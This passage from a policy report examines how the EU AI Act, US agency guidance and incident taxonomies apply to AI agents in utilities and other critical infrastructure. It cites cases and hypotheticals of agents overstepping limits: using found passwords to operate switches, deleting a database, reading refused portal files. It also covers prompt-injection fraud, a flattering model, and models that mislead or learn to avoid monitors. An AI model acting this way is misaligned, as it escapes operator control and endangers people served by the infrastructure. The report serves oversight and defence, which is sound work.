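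The exemption for learning systems may not cover this retraining, because Recital 128 of the Act describes such systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and here engineers retrain the model. But the supplier doesn't need the exemption, because it planned the retraining and the definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes. It would be less clear whether the retraining was a substantial modification if the supplier had planned nothing and the retraining slightly changed which overloads the model missed.

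Several minor updates could also together amount to a substantial modification. CERRE's paper suggests checking for this periodically, but acknowledges that doing so would add to the cost of compliance.

Whether replacing the language model counts as a substantial modification is open to dispute. The supplier could write in its first assessment that it expects to replace the model about once a year and that any replacement must pass 500 test cases, then argue that it had foreseen the change. A regulator might answer that the supplier had foreseen only that a change would come, because it couldn't know how an unreleased model would behave. Recital 128 partly supports the regulator, because it gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. Replacing the model that writes every switching order seems at least as significant.

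CERRE's paper argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the rule, so that providers aren't discouraged from improving their systems. It leaves open whether the rule covers a vendor's replacement of the underlying model, and calls for guidance. It is unclear whether an improvement "affects" compliance. If the new model drafts better orders, the degree to which the agent meets the accuracy requirement changes, and that might be enough to count as an effect.

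Until the Commission settles this, the cautious course is for the supplier to do a new assessment. The supplier does the assessment itself, so it doesn't have to wait for a regulator, but it would have to repeat most of the tests that involve switching orders.

The AI company doesn't become the provider of the grid agent by replacing its own model, but it must make a written agreement with the agent's supplier on the information, access and help the supplier needs to comply. In 2026, the European Union added fines for breaking this rule. According to CERRE's paper, the Act contains little on how companies should tell each other about changes, so the supplier would be wise to include advance notice of new models in the agreement.

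The new permission is a clearer case of substantial modification. In the original design, a dispatcher could stop a bad order before it reached the switches. Without that check, an error by the agent can cause an overload, so the first assessment's conclusions about human oversight and risk may no longer hold. In CERRE's paper, one example of a change that may affect compliance is adding functions that let a system use outside tools and act more autonomously. The agent's purpose has arguably changed as well, from advising on switching to doing it.

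Because the utility made this change, it becomes the provider and takes on the technical documentation, the conformity assessment and the monitoring plan. The supplier is no longer the provider of that agent, but it must share documentation, warn the utility about known failures and give it access for testing. An administrator could cause all this by adding one permission to one account, which she might well regard as an ordinary access request. Utilities therefore need to connect their access controls to their legal reviews.

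The utility could avoid becoming the provider if the supplier had already tested the agent with control of the switches and included that option in the first assessment. CERRE's paper notes that the breadth of that assessment affects who has to reassess the system later. Customers will presumably prefer agents with broad assessments, which could tempt a supplier to list many options and test each one lightly. No outside body would check the supplier's work before the sale.

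A different rule applies if the utility connects an ordinary office assistant to the switches. The utility becomes the provider here too, because it has given a high-risk purpose to an assistant that was not high-risk before. The assistant's maker doesn't have to help under this rule if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. CERRE's paper finds it unclear whether the maker might still have to help as the supplier of a component.

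### When the agent changes its own role

All three changes involved a decision by a company. An agent might also start doing high-risk work without a company deciding that it should. Suppose the office assistant has to find out why a work order is stuck, finds an old password for the switching system in a shared folder, and uses it to operate a switch and clear the problem. Nobody has altered the assistant or its intended purpose, so it is hard to identify a modification or a new provider.

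CERRE's paper concludes that the Act's rule on changes of purpose is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. General-purpose assistants also lack a first conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare their later behaviour with. The paper recommends that the Commission clarify how to divide responsibility between the agent's maker and the organisation that runs it, but doesn't propose a division.

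Employees can cause a similar problem gradually. In another of the paper's examples, a company gives all staff a general assistant, and the HR department starts using it to compare job applicants, which is close to a high-risk use. A strict reading of the rule would turn many ordinary users into providers, with duties they could hardly fulfil, while a loose reading would let high-risk uses spread without an assessment.

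Official work on agents is at an early stage. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Act's Advisory Forum met on 16 November and discussed AI companions or AI agents as possible subjects for future advice. In the meantime, a utility can prevent much of the problem by ensuring that an office assistant has no route to the switches.

### The postponement, the guidelines and the standards

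The duties for high-risk infrastructure systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the articles on monitoring and incident reports, but those articles apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they are delayed too.

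The European Commission has not finished its guidance on the rules. Its guidelines on classification were due by 2 February 2026, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft in November. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, a newsletter from EU AI Regulation Decoded, says the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. These guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, and in June the Commission was still preparing separate guidance on substantial modification.

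Technical standards are further behind. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that companies relying on a harmonised standard are automatically deemed to comply with the corresponding law once the Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed both the Commission's original April 2025 deadline for the high-risk standards and the extended deadline of August 2025.

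By late October 2026 the Commission had cited one standard, EN 18286, and the rest were still in development. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that if a provider follows EN 18286, its quality management system is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. That system must include procedures for managing modifications, so the standard may help a provider organise its decisions about them. But the presumption, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, covers the provider's procedures and not a particular version of its agent.

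Because the standards have so much legal weight, it matters how the standards bodies write them. On 27 November the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness about the bodies' work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The case for the delay and the case against it

The Omnibus attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance and to governments' delays in setting up national authorities. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* reports that lawmakers expected these problems to raise companies' costs significantly. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* calls the reasons operational rather than political, because companies would have faced duties without finished specifications or, in some countries, the institutions to enforce them. The argument is especially strong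 for infrastructure, where providers assess themselves and, without a standard for robustness, would each have chosen their own tests.

The delay doesn't guarantee that the standards will be ready. The Commission proposed linking the duties to the availability of standards and guidance, but lawmakers chose a fixed date. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. If the standards bodies miss their next deadline too, suppliers could face much the same problem in December 2027.

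Some of the duties also depend less on standards. A supplier can keep logs and report a serious disruption within two days without an agreed test for robustness. Lawmakers could have brought in those duties first, at least in countries with an authority to receive the reports. The EU's NIS2 directive on cyber security already requires many utilities to report significant incidents. But it is about the security of networks and information systems, so it may not cover an agent that overloads a transformer through a poor decision.

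The objection with the longest-lasting consequences concerns systems already in use. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change. The postponement therefore gives suppliers 16 more months to sell systems that may stay exempt for years, and gives their customers a reason to put off improvements that would end the exemption.

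The Act's preamble treats a "significant" design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so the uncertainty about replacing a language model also affects this exemption. If the utility bought its grid agent in November 2027 and a new model counted as a significant change, the exemption might last only until the AI company retired the old model, perhaps a year later. If a new model didn't count, the agent could stay exempt for as long as the utility used it, even after the supplier had replaced the model several times.

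## Lifecycle guidance for operational technology

The EU's duties for high-risk infrastructure systems won't apply until December 2027. A utility that wants to put AI near its pumps or breakers before then, or outside Europe, will mostly be working from voluntary guidance. Much of this guidance follows a system's lifecycle. The FDA's change plans and the EU's rule on substantial modification deal mainly with the moment when a system changes, but a lifecycle standard sets duties for every stage from design to retirement. For the water utility's maintenance agent, they might look like this:

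| Stage | Typical duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Decide what the system may do and what happens when it fails | The agent may propose taking a pump out of service but can't switch one off |
| Procurement | Get the supplier's commitments in writing | The supplier must give notice of a new model |
| Deployment | Test the system away from live equipment, then restrict its access | The agent spends a month drafting orders that nobody carries out |
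| Operation | Monitor the system, keep logs and keep staff able to take over | A supervisor checks a sample of orders against the state of the pumps |
| Change | Retest whatever the change could affect | Engineers rerun the test jobs when the agent gets a new tool |
| Retirement | Revoke access and keep the records | The utility deletes the agent's account and archives its logs |

Operational technology (OT) makes the change stage more demanding. A pump controller may stay in service for 20 years, while a supplier may retire a language model after about a year. An agent connected to that controller could go through about 20 models before the utility replaces the controller.

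### The December 2025 principles

On 3 December 2025, CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Agencies from the Five Eyes countries, Germany and the Netherlands took part.

The principles cover machine learning, large language models and AI agents. The agencies show where each is likely to appear using the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into levels. Level 0 contains the sensors and actuators, level 1 the controllers that run them, level 2 the supervisory systems for one process, and level 3 those for a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. The agencies' examples mention agents only at levels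 4 and 5. The electricity utility's agent would also work below those levels, because it changes settings that control equipment as well as filing work orders on the business network.

Under the first principle, "Understand AI", operators should learn how AI fails and agree who is responsible for what at each stage of the AI lifecycle. The agencies' lifecycle, taken from earlier British and American guidance, has four stages: secure design, secure procurement or development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. Updates belong to the last stage, and retirement has no stage of its own. The agencies also worry that staff who rely on AI will forget how to run equipment by hand. They recommend training people to check AI's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or the sound of a machine.

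The second principle is to consider whether to use AI in the plant, since an established tool may do the job. In the agencies' fictional example, a company wants a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It will consider the project a success if downtime falls by 25 per cent and maintenance costs fall by 15 per cent. It also requires false alarms to be rare.

That last requirement is harder to meet than it sounds, because failures are rare too. Suppose the model makes 1,000 checks, and in 20 of them the generator will fail within 30 days. If the model catches 90 per cent of the failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy generators, it raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Crews responding to these alarms would find nothing wrong almost three times out of four. To make half the alarms correct, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1.8 per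 cent. The agencies advise operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults in this way.

Under the third principle, operators set up governance and testing, with defined roles for senior managers, plant engineers and security staff. Tests should begin on dedicated test equipment and move to realistic systems with real hardware before anyone tries the AI in production. CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners concede that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for industrial plants.

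The fourth principle covers oversight and fail-safes, which matter most for agents. But both of the agencies' worked examples are about predictive tools, and in the monitoring example the model can only read plant data. Jennifer Ewbank, a former CIA official, writes in HSToday that the document gives specific attention to agents in systems that control physical processes. That description is generous, because few of the document's recommendations are specific to agents, although they are within its scope.

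### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. The advice would also apply to most of the agents in these examples, because a language model chooses their steps.

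"Safety" here means functional safety, which depends on equipment working correctly so that it doesn't harm people or property. Putting a whole evening's load on one transformer would therefore be a safety decision, since an overload can destroy the transformer. A work order to take Pump 2 out of service on Thursday is less clear. It looks like scheduling, but it could leave a district short of water if another pump is already out. The agencies don't define "safety decision", but a utility could reasonably classify a decision by asking what would happen if the agent were wrong and nobody noticed before the equipment changed state.

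Language models may still advise people. The agencies list decision support and maintenance scheduling among the models' possible benefits. They also warn that false information can lead operators to make unsafe decisions, so having a person make the final choice doesn't remove the risk.

### Human oversight and fail-safes

If an AI system only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest putting them through the plant's existing process for approving changes. If it influences control directly, a problem can escalate before an operator knows about it. The agencies therefore advise operators to limit AI control without a human in the loop, and to use safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention.

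Suppose the water utility lets an agent set pump speeds so that a storage tank fills when electricity is cheap. An operator must step in if the water falls below an upper threshold. If it reaches a lower one, the ordinary controller discards the agent's settings and returns to its old fixed program. The gap between the thresholds has to give the operator enough time:

gap ≥ fastest rate of fall × time the operator needs

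If the level in the tank can fall by 1.5 metres an hour and an operator needs 20 minutes to notice, understand and respond, the thresholds must be at least half a metre apart. Some processes change too fast for an operator to respond. A fault on a power line can do damage in well under a second, so the protection has to be automatic.

The agencies ask for this kind of fallback, either to traditional automation or to manual operation. They want operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be to trigger it, and to add the new failure modes to their safety procedures and incident plans. The older controller has to be kept in working order, and staff have to remember how to use it.

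A fallback triggered only by results may come too late, because an agent can appear to work well in conditions its designers never considered. Al-Refai and colleagues describe a remedy from ISO 21448, a car industry safety standard. Designers define the conditions in which a system should operate, and the system must detect when it has left them and fall back. For the tank, the conditions might include at least three working pumps and no firefighters drawing water nearby.

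The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI, so that the AI has no standing access to the plant. This suits a predictive tool well, because someone who stole its credential could not use it to reach a controller. But an agent that changes pump speeds needs a way to send commands into the plant, so this advice is a strong reason to limit agents to recommendations. Where an AI system does act, the agencies want its identity in the logs to differ from those of people and ordinary machines.

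### What to ask of vendors

A utility may acquire AI without setting out to buy it, because some industrial devices now have it built in and may need an internet connection to use it. The December principles recommend negotiating contracts in which the vendor:

- explains the AI features in detail and supplies a software bill of materials, which is a list of the product's components;
- identifies where the models in its products run;
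- reports any sign that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately;
- accepts limits on how it uses the operator's data, including for training;
- lets the operator decide when to turn AI features on or off.

Operators should also ask whether the product can run on their own premises without a constant connection to the vendor.

The duty to report bad advice covers more than ordinary vulnerability disclosure. The version of GPT-4o that flattered its users had no security vulnerability in the usual sense, but a vendor with this clause in its contract would have had to warn a utility about the flattery. An agent's owner would need advance notice of a new model just as much as warnings about bad advice, but the agencies don't specifically list it.

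### NIST's planned profile

NIST is preparing advice for the same operators. Its AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide that divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A profile adapts the framework to one field. In a short concept note dated 7 April, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) propose a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. It would help operators choose ways to manage risk and explain their requirements to developers and suppliers.

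The note says it will address "deterministic behavior", which is hard to get from a language model because developers usually build in some randomness. An operator can often reduce the randomness, but the model could then give the same wrong answer every time. In some of the note's examples, the deterministic part is outside the AI, such as the fail-safe controllers on autonomous robots and vehicles. This is similar to the approach in NIST's tenets for agent identity, where a separate program with fixed rules decides whether to allow the model's proposed actions.

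The profile would also cover graceful degradation, in which a system loses abilities gradually instead of failing all at once. If the tank agent lost one of its level sensors, it might keep to a narrower range of speeds and alert the control room. Sheh and Stanley also want rigorous testing and common definitions. "Safety" means functional safety to a plant engineer but may mean avoiding harmful text to an AI developer, so the December agencies had to explain which meaning they intended.

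The note's first example is agents that respond to cyber security incidents autonomously, with tested and verified guardrails. Speed is a good reason to use an agent for this, but the agent would need broad access to be useful. On an office network, an employee might lose an afternoon's work to a mistaken quarantine. If the agent cut off a pump controller, operators could lose sight of the pump in the middle of an attack. The December agencies would presumably want a person to approve that step, even though this would slow the response. The profile will need to specify whether disconnecting a controller is a security action or a form of plant control.

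There is little sign of a draft so far. NIST's *Concept Note* page invites people to join a mailing list and a planned Slack channel. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed only the concept note, and NIST announced there that it was revising the framework on which the profile depends. It is unclear whether a draft followed later that year. NIST published a preliminary draft of a separate Cyber AI Profile in December 2025, which drew more than 1,400 comments according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026), so the infrastructure profile may also take a while to finish.

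### Inventories and configuration records

Other proposals add details that the principles and the concept note leave open. The December agencies recommend an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them. Lovejoy would require organisations to keep a registry of AI systems and agents in critical environments. Her lifecycle has seven parts: registration, testing and certification, deployment controls, monitoring, policy enforcement, incident response and retirement. Her company, Kyndryl, promotes its own agent registry, and she gives no results from using it.

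Lovejoy is partly concerned with "shadow AI", which staff use without approval. A registry will omit these agents if nobody registers them. A utility could make its registry more complete by refusing to issue credentials to unregistered agents, although an employee could still give an agent her own password.

A name on a list also doesn't show what an agent consists of on a given day. Quessada-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, proposes recording each part separately, including the model, prompts, tools and policies. Nobody may edit a recorded version, so any change creates a new one. A "release baseline" then lists the exact versions that make up the whole system. Two releases of the maintenance agent might compare like this:

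| Part | Release 14 | Release 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier's March version | Supplier's March version |
| Instructions | Version 9 | Version 10 |
| Tools | Read records; draft orders | Read records; draft orders; order parts |
| Access policy | Version 4 | Version 4 |

A reviewer can see at once that the instructions and tools have changed but the access policy hasn't, and can ask whether anyone considered what the new tool should be allowed to buy. The grid's mandatory configuration baseline might not show any of this.

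The model also traces which other parts a change affects. Suppose each part has one of three impact levels: none, possible or confirmed. When one part changes, a program raises the levels of the parts that depend on it, then of the parts that depend on those. Each part's level can rise at most twice and never falls, so for an agent with 40 parts the program stops after at most 80 increases. Quessada-Vial proves a more general version of this and shows that, under her assumptions, the process always arrives at a single answer.

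She built a working version and tested it with three popular tools for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Nine scenarios about the effects of changes gave identical results each time she repeated them, which shows that the bookkeeping is consistent. But she wrote the scenarios herself for the same study, and she hasn't tried the system in a large industrial deployment. She leaves agents that learn from experience or build up long-term memory to future work. Like the grid's baseline, the record could also lack a change that a supplier made to a model on its own computers.

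### Lifecycle management for hospital agents

The framework that Prakash and colleagues propose for hospitals has five layers and covers more of the lifecycle. The first is the register that names an owner for each agent. The second settles conflicts between agents, so that one planning a patient's discharge can't override one checking the safety of her medication. The third limits the patient data that agents can see and remember. The fourth checks each action against policy and can shut an agent down. The fifth gives every agent an expiry date and revokes its credentials when it retires, which fills the gap at the end of the lifecycle in the agencies' December guidance.

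Prakash and colleagues tested the framework only by simulating hospitals. After six simulated months, a medium-sized hospital using it took 3.1 days to revoke a retired agent's credentials, compared with 15.5 days under a simplified version of NIST's general framework. Hospitals never reached the second of the paper's four maturity levels with a registry alone, and they reached it in only about one run in five with the full framework.

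The researchers' framework was almost certain to win the comparison, because they assumed that it would detect 78 to 92 per cent of problems and that the NIST version would detect 25 to 50 per cent. The framework's targets for revocation are also surprisingly loose. Even a hospital at the highest level may take 48 hours to revoke a credential, far longer than the PocketOS agent needed to delete a database.

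The simulation also showed incidents rising to about 2.8 times their usual rate when the central system partly failed. The multiplier depends on the simulation's assumptions, but this weakness of central control is real and would be worse in a plant. A pump's fallback therefore has to work when the system that supervises the agents is down.

### A risk framework for agents

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*, then held a workshop to rank priorities for the field. A risk management framework for agents ranked tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness. They argue that NIST's framework and ISO standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 are sound foundations but don't adequately cover systems that keep making decisions after deployment.

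The framework would limit an agent's independence and enforce those limits with technical controls. New abilities, such as changing production systems or creating other agents, would trigger a formal review. Staff would assess the whole series of steps an agent takes as well as the result. Records would link each action to the agent's configuration, its permissions and the person supervising it. An operator could use much of this to decide when an agent's original approval no longer covers what it does.

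No such framework exists yet, and building a prototype is one of the projects the paper proposes. Gekker and colleagues intend the framework as a practical blueprint, not a government compliance standard. Some of them work for companies that sell AI security testing or agent monitoring, which they disclose. RAND, the research organisation that employs several of the others, arranged an independent peer review.

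Al-Refai and colleagues found similar gaps in their survey of research on power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputing and communication networks. In all four fields, agents lacked standard evaluations of trustworthiness and adequate human oversight. They suggest graded certification like that in aviation, where more dangerous functions need stronger evidence. An agent that summarises alarms might need only modest testing, while one that sets pump speeds would need much more.

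### Voluntary guidance or mandatory minimums

None of these documents requires a utility to do anything. The agencies state that all actions under their December principles are voluntary. The framework for AI in critical infrastructure that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published in November 2024 is also voluntary. According to Ewbank, it covers all 16 sectors and divides responsibilities among five groups of stakeholders. It deals with attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how organisations design or install those systems.

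A month later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found a gap in DHS's guidance to the sectors on assessing AI risks. According to Ewbank, the guidance didn't fully address how likely an attack was and how much harm it could do. DHS agreed to improve it.

An assessment needs both the likelihood and the cost of a failure to set priorities. Suppose a utility expects its agent to file a bad work order once every two years at a cost of $20,000, and to burn out a transformer once in 200 years at a cost of $5 million. The first risk costs $10,000 a year on average and the second $25,000, so the rarer event deserves more attention. But nobody has reliable figures for agents, so the hospital simulation had to use assumed ones. A legal duty to estimate likelihood would produce a lot of guesses at first, but people could challenge and correct them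 once they were written down.

Ewbank wants DHS and CISA to set mandatory minimum requirements for agents in critical infrastructure. She argues that voluntary guidance lags behind companies' deployment of agents and that attackers are getting faster. She cites Booz Allen Hamilton, which sells cyber defence products and reported that intruders in 2025 took less than 30 minutes on average to start moving through a network. She would also require AI-specific risk assessments in the most dangerous sectors and give the federal agency responsible for each sector explicit authority to examine agents and set standards. She believes all this is possible within existing policy authority, but giving the sector agencies explicit authority may require new law.

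Some of her minimum requirements would be easier to enforce than others. Operators already know how to log an agent's actions and isolate it from systems it doesn't need, and an inspector can check both. A documented way for people to override consequential decisions is also practical, though it would not have saved PocketOS's database. Protection against prompt injection is the hardest to put into a rule. No known method reliably prevents these attacks, so a regulator could not sensibly require immunity, but it could require tests or limits on what a hijacked agent can reach.

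The main argument for voluntary, sector-led rules is that operators know their equipment better than regulators do. The December agencies acknowledge that capturing rare safety problems takes the expertise of people who operate the plant. A federal official is unlikely to know how many pumps Eastfield needs on a given day. Detailed rules can also remain in force after they stop being useful, as Alrich argues about the grid's 35-day patch checks. The EU set legal duties before the technical standards were ready and had to postpone those duties. Voluntary guidance is quicker to publish and easier to correct. Companies may also speak more openly about failures to an agency that can't fine them, although OpenAI had no clear duty to report the Medicare breach and was slow to report it.

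These are good arguments against detailed federal rules but weaker ones against a few basic duties, because a utility doesn't bear all the consequences of its mistakes. If a pumping station fails, households and hospitals lose water whether or not they had any say in choosing the agent. The operators most likely to follow voluntary advice were probably careful already. NERC's standards for the grid show that rules can be both sector-specific and mandatory.

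Lovejoy's position is somewhere between the two. She prefers tiered, risk-based governance to heavily prescriptive rules, and wants government to set minimum outcomes while industry builds the controls. However, she recommends mandatory fail-safes and human override for energy, and mandatory security certification for defence systems. Fail-safes are a sensible place to start because a regulator can test them without settling how AI works or how often it fails. For example, the regulator could require a water utility to switch off its agents for a day each year and show that it can still supply water.

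## Shared vocabularies for agent risks and incidents

A utility has little experience of its own from which to estimate how often an agent will make a costly mistake, so it needs reports from other organisations. Those reports are hard to combine if each organisation counts something different. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65 per cent of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident, with effects such as exposed data and disrupted operations. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, mentions an AI laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. These figures could both be accurate, because the survey counts companies while the laboratory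 counts test runs, and the two may define an incident differently.

The same problem could mislead a regulator. One water company might report 40 agent incidents in a year because it counts every forbidden command that its permissions blocked, while another reports two because it counts only commands that interrupted the supply. A regulator who ranked companies by their totals would visit the first company before the second, even though only the second reported interruptions.

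Industrial engineers were arguing about what counts as a cyber incident before AI agents arrived. Control Global's *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?* criticizes people in insurance and medical devices for assuming that unintentional events in control systems don't count. Its counterexamples include a 2008 power cut in Florida that affected about three million people, which the article attributes to an operator's unexplained actions. Agents will cause more unintentional damage of this kind.

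### Control incidents and near-misses

On 16 October 2026, three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices and official definitions for some of these events. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although the agencies think some of it may suit organisations that only use such agents. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST presents it as a step towards bringing AI into existing incident-response practice, a goal in the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan.

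An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents do something significant that nobody instructed them to do and thereby break a rule, control or security measure that the operator set to limit the task or keep people in charge. The rule can be implicit. A "near-miss" is an event that stops short of this but carries an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of it.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, which an AI system causes, from a cybersecurity incident, which federal law defines by the threat to information or an information system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. An agent can also cause a control incident without any hacking, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving physical equipment. If a utility's agent opened a valve against its instructions, the utility could therefore call the event a control incident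 even if no attacker was involved and no data leaked.

Actions that result from a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, because the definition covers instructions from attackers as well as from the operator. The invoice fraud in the Five Eyes scenario would therefore not be a control incident, though the agent changed a supplier's bank details against its owner's wishes. The exclusion makes sense because counting attacks would mislead a developer who wants to know how often its model exceeds its task without being provoked, and because attacks and unprovoked actions need different remedies.

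Some events fit both categories. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction for the procurement agent to change an account number, the contract system rejects the change, and the agent then finds an administrator's password and uses it. The attacker supplied the goal, but the agent chose the method. The agencies write that injected actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, which suggests someone would have to decide which part of the event mattered more.

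Organisations will also interpret "significant" differently, so their counts will differ. Under the practices, each organisation sets its own criteria and severity scores, and common severity scores are left for future work. If a permission rule blocks an agent from writing to a pump controller, there is no incident because the control held, but the attempt may be a near-miss, depending on how likely the agent was to get through by another route. The company with 40 blocked commands could reasonably report 40 near-misses or none.

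Older terms divide incidents differently. In-Q-Tel (2026), a firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, divides AI incidents into intentional ones, such as data poisoning, and unintentional ones, which include data drift and user error as well as unauthorised decisions. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss of control" for cases where human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI and the consequences could be catastrophic. By these definitions, the PocketOS deletion was unintentional and probably a control incident, but well short of a loss of control.

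### The five stages

The ten practices cover five stages of incident handling: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The Medicare case is a useful test of the practices because it happened during an evaluation.

To prepare, a developer gives the agent the least access that the task allows and routes its network traffic through a monitored gateway, with a list of permitted sites where possible. A strict list would have been awkward for an agent researching medical spending on the open web, so the gateway would have had to provide most of the protection. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. They should also test their controls with both people and AI systems, but use AI only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems. A utility should therefore run such tests on a copy of its network.

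According to the National Law Review, the practices for detection call for monitoring the model, the harness (the program that runs the model and its tools), the host computer and the network. Developers should also plant "canaries", decoys that no legitimate task would touch. For example, a water utility could create an unused account for its pump controls and raise an alarm if anyone logs in. Because an agent's output might contain text that misleads the monitor reading it, developers should attack their own monitors before relying on them.

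In the response stage, software automatically stops the affected run and the developer pauses similar agents. Staff revoke any credentials the agent reached and preserve the evidence, including the model's weights and the requests that other systems refused. In a case like Medicare's, those requests show what the agent tried after the portal first refused it. A utility that rents its model could keep the logs but not the weights, so it would need its supplier's help to investigate.

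Recovery means rebuilding from verified copies, then checking that the new controls work, perhaps by replaying the incident to see whether they would have caught it. Incidents during training need extra care because if developers simply penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model might learn to avoid the monitor. Under the practices, developers should therefore use recovery methods that don't make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

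The practices cover reporting to affected parties, government and the public. The developer should notify even organisations whose systems the agent only passed through, and share timelines and transcripts with the people responding there. Reporting is the part of the practices most relevant to the Medicare breach, which happened on 18 June but which OpenAI didn't report to Services Australia until 10 September.

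### Attack types, techniques and harms

OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its list of common flaws in web applications, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 that includes both attacks and failures. In "Agent Goal Hijack", an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, often through a prompt injection. "Identity and Privilege Abuse" covers the misuse of an agent's credentials or inherited authority. "Cascading Failures" are errors that spread from one agent or system to others, and "Rogue Agents" are agents that depart from their intended role.

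These entries help a team check its design, but one incident can fit several of them. The invoice fraud starts with a compromised converter, which OWASP would list under "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities". The planted line is a goal hijack. The agent then uses permissions it shouldn't have had, and a second agent pays the bill because it trusts the first. Four auditors could file this fraud under four different headings, and totals by heading would then make it look like four separate problems.

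MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of how attackers target AI systems. It lists tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, the ways of achieving them. "Credential Access" is a tactic, and "Unsecured Credentials", such as keys left in files, is one of its techniques. Other techniques include "LLM Prompt Injection", "AI Agent Context Poisoning", where the attacker plants false material in an agent's memory, and "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", where the attacker uses the agent's own tools to send data out. An analyst can describe the invoice fraud as a sequence of such steps, which keeps more detail than a single OWASP heading, but ATLAS is designed only for incidents that involve an attacker.

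The EU AI Act classifies by harm. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is "serious" if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's classification doesn't depend on why the system went wrong, so its category covers the widest range of causes. But it covers the narrowest range of outcomes, because it leaves out alarming events that cause no lasting harm.

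The electricity utility's overloaded transformer shows how much this matters for infrastructure. The agent received a bad forecast, followed its instructions and used permissions it was supposed to have. No attacker was involved, so ATLAS has no entry for it. The overload is hard to call a control incident, because the agent broke no rule that it could have recognised, and it isn't a cybersecurity incident in the usual sense. OWASP's "Cascading Failures" fits loosely at best. Of these schemes, only the AI Act's clearly covers a burned-out transformer, and only because of the damage.

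### The three incidents under each scheme

The table applies the published definitions to the public facts. Several of the answers are judgements that a specialist could dispute.

| Scheme | Drift | PocketOS | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control incident (NIST, NSA and CISA) | No: thieves acted, and the agent did nothing | Probably yes | Probably yes, depending on OpenAI's rules for the agent |
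| Cybersecurity incident (US federal definition) | Yes | Probably yes: the data became unavailable | Yes: the agent read non-public files |
| OWASP agentic list | Identity and Privilege Abuse; Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Identity and Privilege Abuse; Tool Misuse and Exploitation; perhaps Rogue Agents | Rogue Agents |
| MITRE ATLAS | Valid Accounts; Unsecured Credentials | None: no attacker | None, unless someone directed the agent; then Exploit Public-Facing Application |
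| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | Doubtful: the theft may have breached data protection duties, but no AI system malfunctioned | Probably not: the host recovered the data | No: none of the listed harms |

The last row is partly hypothetical, because the Act's reporting duty doesn't yet apply in practice and the Medicare breach took place in Australia.

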